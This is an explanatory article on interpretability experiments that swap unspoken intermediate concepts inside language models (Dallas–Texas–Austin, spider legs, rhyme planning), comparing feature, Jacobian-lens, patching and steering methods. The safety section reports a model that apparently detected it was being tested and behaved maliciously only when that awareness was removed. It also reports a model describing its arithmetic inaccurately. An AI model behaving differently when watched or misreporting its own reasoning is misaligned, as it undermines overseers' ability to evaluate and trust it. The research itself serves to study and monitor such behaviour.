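# Swapping intermediate concepts and planned words inside language models

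## Background: unspoken steps, shortcuts and why researchers intervene

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its continuations resemble a very large body of writing. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those rules from the numbers a model computes between input and output. In one kind of experiment, researchers locate the internal trace of a concept that appears nowhere in the text, replace it with the trace of another concept, and check whether the output changes to match. They use these swaps to learn whether a model reaches an answer through intermediate steps or through a memorised link between question and answer.

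### Two completions, two explanations each

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered "Austin". A person working this out would go through Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may also represent Texas internally and use it to reach Austin. Alternatively, Dallas, "capital" and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training text that the first two bring up the third directly.

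Both explanations predict the same output, so repeating the question cannot distinguish them. Asking the model how it reached its answer is not a reliable test either. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. But when they examined its internals, they found one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit.

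The other example is a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the same model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The new line has to make sense and rhyme with "grab it". A model could improvise, adding one plausible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, when no sensible word may fit. Alternatively, it might already represent "rabbit" internally before it begins the line, and write towards that word. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation but found signs of planning.

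### What happens during a forward pass

A model does not work on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and the model converts each token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on each token position carries its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving aside some rescaling, if h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after ℓ layers, then

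h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention output + MLP output.

Of the two added terms, attention moves information between positions, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. The other, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a set of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. In the Dallas prompt, the model must produce the answer at the last word, "is", but the vector at that position contains nothing about Dallas until attention moves that information there.

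After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of numbers. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. The run from tokens to scores is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass, so the line about the rabbit took at least one pass per word. Later passes can use the vectors from earlier positions through attention, so a rhyme word represented at the line break could still affect the text several words later.

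A model's activations are the numbers that change with every prompt, and its weights are the numbers set during training. A swap changes the activations but not the weights.

### Concepts as directions and features

If the Dallas computation represents Texas, it must do so in those vectors. Most work on finding such concepts starts from the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. In the simplest case the subspace is a single direction, given by a fixed list of numbers v that is as long as the residual stream vector h. To measure how much of the concept is present, a researcher multiplies h and v entry by entry and adds up the products. Adding a multiple of v to h increases the amount of the concept, and subtracting one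 reduces it. Swaps depend on this arithmetic working at least roughly.

Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so they don't give researchers a separate direction for each concept. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activity in a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and named the ones that mattered by reading passages of text on which each was active.

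A "Texas feature" is a unit from one training run plus a label that a person chose. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that separate training runs can yield different individual features, even when those features occupy much the same subspaces. This is a reason for caution about any single feature, but it is less of a problem for the claim that a model represents Texas at all, since that claim can rest on the subspace.

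### The two-hop question

The Dallas prompt is a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two facts chained together. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, supplied the usual notation. A subject e1 stands in a first relation r1 to an intermediate e2, and the intermediate stands in a second relation r2 to the answer e3. With the relations as functions,

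r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so r2(r1(e1)) = e3.

| Subject (e1) | First relation (r1) | Intermediate (e2) | Second relation (r2) | Answer (e3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | state containing it | Texas | capital | Austin |
| "Superstition" | singer | Stevie Wonder | mother | Lula |
| Scarlett Johansson | year of birth | 1984 | country hosting that year's Summer Olympics | United States |

The prompt names the subject and both relations. It describes the intermediate, e2, without naming it ("the state containing Dallas"). Some papers call e2 the bridge entity.

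In a latent step, the model computes the intermediate internally and uses it in later computation without writing it out. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, the step is not latent. There is also no latent step if Texas becomes active internally but nothing afterwards depends on it.

A shortcut is a learned association that links the words of the question directly to the answer, bypassing the intermediate. For the Johansson row, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may simply have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same training documents. It would then give the right answer without using 1984 or the Olympics.

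A model can combine several routes to an answer. The paper that introduced the notation predicted this, with routes ranging from matching words that often occur together to multi-hop reasoning, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a two-step route and a shortcut coexist in the Dallas case. Because a model can sometimes both reason and memorise on a single prompt, it makes more sense to ask how much of a given answer came through the intermediate than which of the two the model does.

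Rhymes do not fit the notation, since a couplet has no subject and no relations. The planned word takes the place of the intermediate, but unlike Texas, "rabbit" does get written, several words later. An early representation of the rhyme may therefore also influence the words leading up to it, an effect that two-hop questions lack. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats this as a separate stage, backward planning.

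### Representing a concept and using it

Suppose a researcher finds strong activity along a Texas direction while the model processes the Dallas prompt. This alone doesn't show that the model uses Texas as an unspoken step toward its answer. Text about Dallas is often also about Texas, so the word "Dallas" might activate the Texas direction whatever the question, even one about the city's population.

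Researchers usually detect a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing was especially productive between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of the information that activations contain. A well-known weakness of probes is that they can score highly by memorising which word goes with which label. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels and measuring how well the probe predicts them. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

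A hotel registration card illustrates the gap between recording information and using it. The card has a box for the guest's car number, and most guests fill it in, so anyone who reads the cards can match those cars to rooms. But the garage barrier opens with the room key, and nobody at the hotel has looked at that box for years. Reading the cards won't reveal this. Changing a digit on one card and checking whether the barrier still lifts for that guest will show whether the garage depends on the card.

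Entries of this kind can build up in a language model for two reasons. Layers add to the residual stream, and, as Elhage and colleagues note, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Attention also copies information to places where it may not be used. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give this as a possible reason why probes can read a coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, since the line break may just attend strongly to the word that sets the rhyme. When they replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, the output switched to the new rhyme in only one of the many open models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. The probe results alone could have suggested that several more models plan at the line break.

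The mismatch between what can be decoded and what affects behaviour also occurs outside language models, in both directions. Hu and colleagues report that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the positions showing the objects, but altering those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count, but altering the same positions flipped the answer.

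To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers therefore have to change the representation. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this with a method they named amnesic probing. They removed the information a probe had picked out from the activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their finding that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters for the task.

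An intervention is the stronger test because the prompt and the weights stay the same and only the chosen representation differs. If the output changes, that representation must affect it, directly or indirectly. Replacing a representation is a better test than deleting it because replacement should produce a specific new answer. Deleting Texas should make "Austin" less likely, but almost any damage to the model could do the same. Replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento", which is the answer Lindsey and colleagues got. Random damage is very unlikely to produce that answer, and a direct association from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect it, since the prompt still says Dallas.

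Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component affects the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does in the computation. A single test result can fit several accounts of that role. Later layers also sometimes compensate for the change, so the visible effect understates what the component normally contributes.

### Why it matters for reading a model's reasoning

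Much of the interest in these experiments comes from AI safety, where researchers would like to check a model's reasoning without relying on what it writes. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that latent reasoning is less visible than written reasoning and hard to monitor. If answers mostly come through intermediates that later layers use, researchers can follow the reasoning by reading the intermediates, and can expect a correction to one underlying fact to carry over to the answers that depend on it. If answers mostly come from shortcuts, the intermediates are a misleading record and the correction will not spread. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar problem in safety evaluations, where concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in a model's activations, apparently because the model had detected that it was in a test. Reading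 the activations could not show whether these concepts affected the model's behaviour. The researchers then removed them, and in some cases the model showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before.

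## How one internal concept is exchanged for another

In the safety tests that removed "fictional" from a model's activations, researchers only had to delete a concept. To replace Texas with California, they have to delete one concept and add another in the same places, in a form that later layers can use. They also have to choose which layers and token positions to change, how strongly to change them, and which parts of the model are allowed to respond. Techniques differ in these choices, so two experiments that both report a "swap" may have intervened in quite different ways.

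### Suppressing one group of features and injecting another

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method behind the Dallas experiment. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a second network that they train to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

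a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)).

The encoder matrix W_enc(ℓ) has one row per feature, so each feature computes its own weighted sum of the entries of x(ℓ). JumpReLU sets any result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The CLT then estimates the MLP output y(ℓ) by adding up what all features at that layer and below write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

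Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ), summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features small enough for a person to look through. In the 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the largest CLT trained on a small 18-layer research model replaced that model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original got them right with less than 80% confidence.

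A substitute that agrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for claims about the original. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record whatever part of each MLP output the CLT misses and add it back as a constant, which they call an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling factors at the values they took on that prompt. The corrected substitute then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Freezing also makes the effects between features linear, so that the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

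A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. If a Texas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input.

An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the score of the next token. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the CLT doesn't explain where the missing part came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with about a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained.

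Researchers then group the surviving features by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for a different mix of capitalisation and context. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features strengthen the same later features, so the researchers grouped them into one "supernode". They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough. The "Texas features" in a swap are therefore a group that researchers chose for that prompt.

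The intervention itself takes place in the original model. To suppress a feature, researchers multiply its activation a by a factor M and correct each MLP output the feature writes to:

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ),

where d(ℓ) is what the feature writes to layer ℓ per unit of activation. If a is 4, setting M to 0 subtracts 4d(ℓ), which removes the feature's contribution. Setting M to −1 subtracts 8d(ℓ) and leaves a contribution of the opposite sign. Multiplying does nothing for California, since those features are inactive on the Dallas prompt. Researchers instead run a second prompt on which the model does represent California, such as the same question about a Californian city. They build its graph, take the group that plays the part Texas played in the first, and give those features a chosen activation b on the Dallas prompt, which adds b × d(ℓ).

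Because one CLT feature writes to many layers, this correction can easily count the same effect twice. If researchers made the change at layer 2 and again at layer 3 during an ordinary forward pass, the layer 3 MLP's output would already reflect the first change when the second was added. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They pick a range of layers, calculate all the altered MLP outputs in that range beforehand, and hold the outputs at those values, so only MLPs after the range can respond to the change. They also keep all attention patterns fixed at their values from the run without the intervention.

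The choice of range affects the result. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features influence the answer mainly through features at layer 13 and beyond, which prepare the model to write A, then DA, then DAG. The researchers expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off as they extended the range towards layer 13, and then to shrink, because a range that covers the later features also shields them from the change. In most experiments the team tries several ranges and reports the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for showing that a route exists, but the size of the effect is a poor measure of how much of the answer normally travels along that route. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range as the change spreads. It captures the knock-on effects, but errors build up because the CLT has to encode and decode the altered activity repeatedly.

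Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strength as "somewhat ad-hoc". Setting features to zero often does too little to change the model's prediction, so they use negative multiples. Suppressing the group that promotes A as the next letter had only a minor effect at M = −1 but a visible one at −5. The effect at −1 was small partly because the group contained a single feature, while the group for D contained six. When they inject features, they often set them far above the activations those features normally reach. They suspect this is necessary because their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely. For instance, any part of the Texas representation in an ungrouped feature or an error node remains during the swap.

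With attention frozen, an arrow in the graph from feature A to feature B almost guarantees that suppressing A lowers B, so confirming that effect shows little. The more informative test is whether the change then spreads from B to later features and to the answer as the graph predicts. On 20 prompts in the 18-layer model, the team suppressed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also applied the same disturbances to the corrected substitute and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical), but the two models' responses diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about short chains of features but less reliable for long ones.

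The graph explains little for some prompts. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had led the model to refuse. The graph also misses some steps because it treats attention as fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

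Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs tended to produce even narrower features. A group of features that works for swapping a concept on one prompt may therefore be the wrong group for the same concept on another.

### The Jacobian lens and the coordinate swap

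In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers describe a way to find concept directions without training a substitute for the model. They ask what a small change to the residual stream at one layer does to the words the model goes on to produce. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. If raising entry 5 of the vector at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises entry 2 of the final vector by 0.03, the matching entry of the table is 3. The researchers compute this table for every position t in a text and every position t′ from t onwards, and average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

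J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. On the Dallas prompt, a push towards Texas may mainly raise the score of "Austin", because the answer there is a capital. Across many unrelated texts, the remaining effect should be a higher chance of the word "Texas", either immediately or later in the text.

To see which words an activation h favours at layer ℓ, the researchers skip all the remaining layers, multiply by J(ℓ) instead, and then apply the model's usual final steps:

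lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)).

In this formula, norm is the model's own rescaling, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens called a lens readout. An older method, the logit lens, replaces J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. In the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. The comparison covers only one prompt and includes no intervention, but it is consistent with the Anthropic team's finding that the logit lens gets worse in earlier layers, where the model's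 coordinates differ from those at its output.

Each row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ) corresponds to one token in the vocabulary and has as many entries as the residual stream vector. This row is the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation can be written as a mixture of J-lens vectors in many different ways. The J-space is therefore limited to the points that a few J-lens vectors (usually no more than 25) can produce when combined with nonnegative weights. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the activation's variance. The J-space matters for claims about how the model organises its thinking, but a swap needs only two J-lens vectors, one for the concept being replaced and one for its replacement.

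Let v_s be the vector of the source concept, say "Soccer", and v_t that of the target, say "Rugby". Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix V = [v_s v_t]. The researchers first read how much of each vector the activation h contains:

c = V†h.

V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the pair of amounts that best rebuilds h from the two vectors. They then exchange the two entries of c, an operation written σ, and write the difference back:

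h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c).

With α = 1 this is a plain exchange. A residual stream with three dimensions is enough to follow the arithmetic. Take

v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0),
h = 3v_s + 0.5v_t + (0, 0, 2) = (3.3, 0.4, 2).

The activation contains a lot of the source, a little of the target, and something unrelated in the third dimension.

1. Reading the coordinates gives c = (3, 0.5).
2. Exchanging them gives σ(c) = (0.5, 3), so σ(c) − c = (−2.5, 2.5).
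3. Multiplying by V gives −2.5v_s + 2.5v_t = (−1, 2, 0).
4. Adding this to h gives h′ = (2.3, 2.4, 2).

The new activation equals 0.5v_s + 3v_t + (0, 0, 2). The two concepts have changed places, and the unrelated 2 is untouched.

The pseudoinverse is needed because the two vectors overlap. The simple entry-by-entry measure gives 2.3 for the target, although h contains only 0.5 of it, because the source points partly the same way. Related concepts such as two sports are likely to overlap like this, and an exchange based on the simple measure would move the wrong amounts.

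The formula can be rearranged to show what a swap does in general:

h′ = h + α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

A swap pushes the activation along the line from the source concept to the target concept, in proportion to how far the source coordinate exceeds the target coordinate. If the coordinates are 0.6 and 0.5, the push is only a twenty-fifth as strong as in the example. This fits the researchers' observation that failed swaps were concentrated where the source concept was only weakly present in the lens beforehand. Raising the swap strength, α, can compensate. With α = 2, the example ends at (1.3, 4.4, 2), with coordinates of −2 and 5.5, which overshoots an exchange much as a negative multiple does with CLT features. In a test that exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 of 192.

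In the sports experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer" without intervention and "Rugby" when they applied the swap at every token position. The swap itself left the prompt, the weights and everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. Later layers could respond to the change, unlike the MLPs inside the range of a constrained patch.

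Other experiments swap concepts across a band of layers. Exchanging the coordinates again at the next layer would restore the first concept, so these swaps have to clamp the coordinates, that is, hold them at their exchanged values. The band has to be in the middle of the model because lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show the token the model is about to write.

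Researchers can apply the same swap formula to vectors from two earlier methods, but the choice of vectors affects the result. The logit lens provides vectors without any computation, and the tuned lens fits a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On a question with the unspoken step Mars and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from a fairly early layer and ranked Mars lower. The Anthropic team found that swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer considerably more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors, in all three sizes of Claude model they tried. A direction that predicts the answer well is apparently not the best one for changing the steps that lead to it.

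The main weakness of the J-lens is its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so it has no vector for a concept whose name spans several tokens. When the unspoken step in a question was photosynthesis, the closest readout was the fragment "phot". Some concepts have no short name in any language. If a swap fails on such a concept, the model may still be using it in a form that the J-lens vectors do not match.

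### Whole activations and difference vectors

Researchers can also swap concepts without identifying the concept's direction. In activation patching, they run a source prompt, save the residual stream vector at a chosen layer and position, and then run the original prompt, replacing its vector there with the saved one. Ma and Rui did this at the line break of a couplet. The patch doesn't change earlier computations or the vectors at other positions in the same layer, and everything later runs as usual.

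The older idea behind this is the interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed in 2020 and 2021 to test guesses about the steps a network goes through. Suppose someone thinks that a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two, and that a particular vector holds this subtotal. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 again with the vector from the 4 + 5 + 6 run. If the guess is right, the network should output 12, which is the answer to neither original problem, because the subtotal is now 9 and the last number is still 3. The swap from Texas to California follows the same logic, with a state in place of the subtotal.

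For a two-hop question, the saved vector contains everything the source prompt put there, not just the intermediate concept. A vector from the question about the capital of a Californian city's state may hold California, but also the city, the grammar of the sentence and, at a late enough layer, the word "Sacramento". If the output changes to "Sacramento", the patch may have moved the answer instead of the intermediate. Using a source prompt with a different answer helps. A question about the largest city in the same state leads to "Los Angeles", so if its vector makes the Dallas prompt produce "Sacramento", the patch has not simply copied the source prompt's answer.

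Activation patching is most useful for finding where in the model a step happens. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5's lens readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Patching whole activations confirmed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that patching identifies which parts of a network matter but doesn't give interpretable weights to the connections between them. Testing many places is also slow because each patch needs its own forward pass.

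Averaging reduces the unwanted content. To build a mean-difference vector, researchers collect activations from many texts that involve the concept, average them, and subtract the average over texts that do not:

m = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it).

The Anthropic team made a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. For the intermediate concepts in two-hop questions, they used a stricter method, averaging over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. Averaging tends to cancel out anything that varies freely among the prompts, so neither the clue nor the answer should dominate. Adding a multiple of a concept's vector to the residual stream is called steering. To swap Texas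 for California, the team subtracted a multiple of the Texas vector and added a multiple of the California vector.

Simple steering adds the same vector whatever the activation already contains, whereas a coordinate swap measures the activation first. *J-Space* notes that a steering direction built from contrasting examples may also include other differences between the two sets. If the Texas passages mention oil more often than the rest, for example, the vector will partly represent oil.

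Averages also provide a way around the one-token limit. In what they call the template lens, the Anthropic researchers took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear. For word w at a given layer, with μ_w the average activation at the end of its passages, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance of the activations, the vector is

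t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ).

Each word's vector is a mean difference corrected by an inverse covariance, which reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary widely whatever the word. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven vector changed the answer to "German". Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" could not produce this change. The method needs a few hundred forward passes per word and a list of words fixed in advance. Template readouts also sometimes show the final answer prematurely, in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

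### Precision, training and known limits

| Technique | What researchers change | What they hold fixed | What they need first | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress and inject | Contributions of two feature groups to MLP outputs over a range of layers | Attention patterns, and MLP outputs within the range | A trained CLT, and a graph for each of two prompts | Missing or overly narrow features, hand-made groups, unexplained attention |
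| J-lens coordinate swap | The amounts of two vectors in the residual stream | Everything outside the plane of the two vectors, at the layer of the swap | One averaged matrix per layer | One-token concepts only, and weak effects if the source is barely present |
| Activation patching | The whole vector at a chosen layer and position | Vectors at other positions in the same layer | A matched source prompt | Anything else that differs between the prompts comes along |
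| Mean-difference steering | The residual stream, by a fixed amount along one direction | Everything outside that direction, at the layer of the change | Sets of example texts | Traits that go together with the concept in the examples |

Suppressing and injecting features relies most on a trained substitute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with five million features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training. Researchers can then use the graph to identify concepts to look for, including ones that nobody had thought to test. The Jacobian lens needs only backward passes through the model, and averaging over ten texts was enough to give better readouts than the logit and tuned lenses. It also produces candidate concepts without hand-labelling, but only those with a one-token name.

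A narrow change can leave most of a concept in place. When the Anthropic team split their mean-difference vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance but had most of the effect on what the model reported. Patching the whole activation replaces the old vector completely at that location, but the result cannot then be attributed to one concept.

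The feature method and the coordinate swap have mostly different weaknesses. Gaps in a CLT's features don't affect a J-lens vector, and a CLT, unlike the J-lens, isn't limited to concepts with one-token names. If the same swap worked with both methods, it would be hard to attribute the result to a flaw in either one. Published results come close, since both methods have redirected two-hop answers, but the feature swaps were done on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the coordinate swaps on later Claude models.

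## Swapping the unspoken middle step of a two-step question

Lindsey and colleagues published their swap from Texas to California in March 2025. Other researchers have since run similar tests with different methods, other kinds of questions, and open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt, features active on "Dallas" activate a group of Texas features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers named "say a capital" because it pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both strengthen a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. The graph also contains the shortcut alongside this route.

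The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time, clamping each group to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. The model therefore seems to work out which state is relevant separately from what kind of answer the sentence needs. It named the capitals of other states when the Dallas features were suppressed, and completed the sentence with something other than a capital when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

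Because constrained patching guarantees some of the internal effects, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the changes in output. They also named and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

For the swap, they built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". It had the same shape, but with a California group instead of the Texas group and "say Sacramento" instead of "say Austin". When they replaced the Texas group with the California group on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

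The swap also worked with other places, including some that are not US states, but the researchers had to inject the features for non-states more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on this prompt. That is plausible, since the sentence asks about "the state containing Dallas", and the mechanism that maps US states to their capitals may not work equally well for other places. The stronger injections are also weaker evidence of what the model does without intervention, because they push features further beyond their normal range.

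The Dallas example was also selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They offer the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common those mechanisms are.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

The Dallas result might depend on the transcoder, which nobody outside Anthropic could inspect for Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a similar question without a transcoder, through the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. An automatic procedure picked out 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. The researchers then chose 23 of them by hand whose descriptions, written by another language model, seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude: Dallas,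 state, Texas (only two neurons), capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of the same type, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is consistent with the state already being available and the neuron helping to convert it into its capital.

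The six groups may match across the two models partly because the researchers knew which groups to look for when selecting them. They also did not replace Texas with another state, so the experiment lacks the specific prediction that makes a swap convincing.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests whether the Dallas question is typical of capital questions. The researchers had a language model, rather than a person, group the features for 100 two-hop questions, half with a US state as the intermediate and half with a country. It found a group for the intermediate in 97 of them, and human reviewers found that the features existed in two of the other three. Setting the intermediate's features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. The same happened on questions that the model under study had got wrong, which suggests that it represented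 the right intermediate too weakly on some of them. The features therefore influence the answer, but this evidence too comes from suppressing and amplifying features, not swapping them.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) repeated the swap on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, using J-lens vectors instead of features. They changed only the vector at the token "Dallas" after layer 21, removing its Texas component and adding a California component four times as large. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 92% before the change and "Sacramento" a probability of 89% after it.

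On a larger set of questions asking for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city, the same edit could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time. The set included only questions that the model had answered correctly and whose words were single tokens, which makes the swap more likely to succeed. Even so, a flaw in Claude's transcoder and an unrelated flaw in Gemma's J-lens are unlikely to have both produced "Sacramento".

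The effect of the edit depends on the layer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports a coarser test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The researchers replaced the entire vector at the city's last token with one from a city in another country. After replacements between layers 4 and 12, the model gave the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. The rate fell to 58% at layer 20 and zero at layer 24. A vector from another city in the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time.

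The high early rates are weak evidence about the intermediate, because replacing everything at the city's token in an early layer is much like typing a different city. The drop to zero is more informative, because it shows that by layer 24 the rest of the model has taken the information it uses from the city's position. Zahedi and colleagues found a similar limit in Gemma on simpler questions that name a country and ask for its capital. Edits to the country's vector stopped working after layer 21 or 22, a point they call the handoff. A swap of the right concept can therefore fail because it is made in too late a layer.

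### From the spider to fifty questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, applies the coordinate swap to a wider range of questions. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the Anthropic team swapped the spider and ant coordinates at all token positions, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". A model with damaged activations might well guess another small number, so "6" is a less distinctive answer than "Sacramento", and the example needs the support of a larger test.

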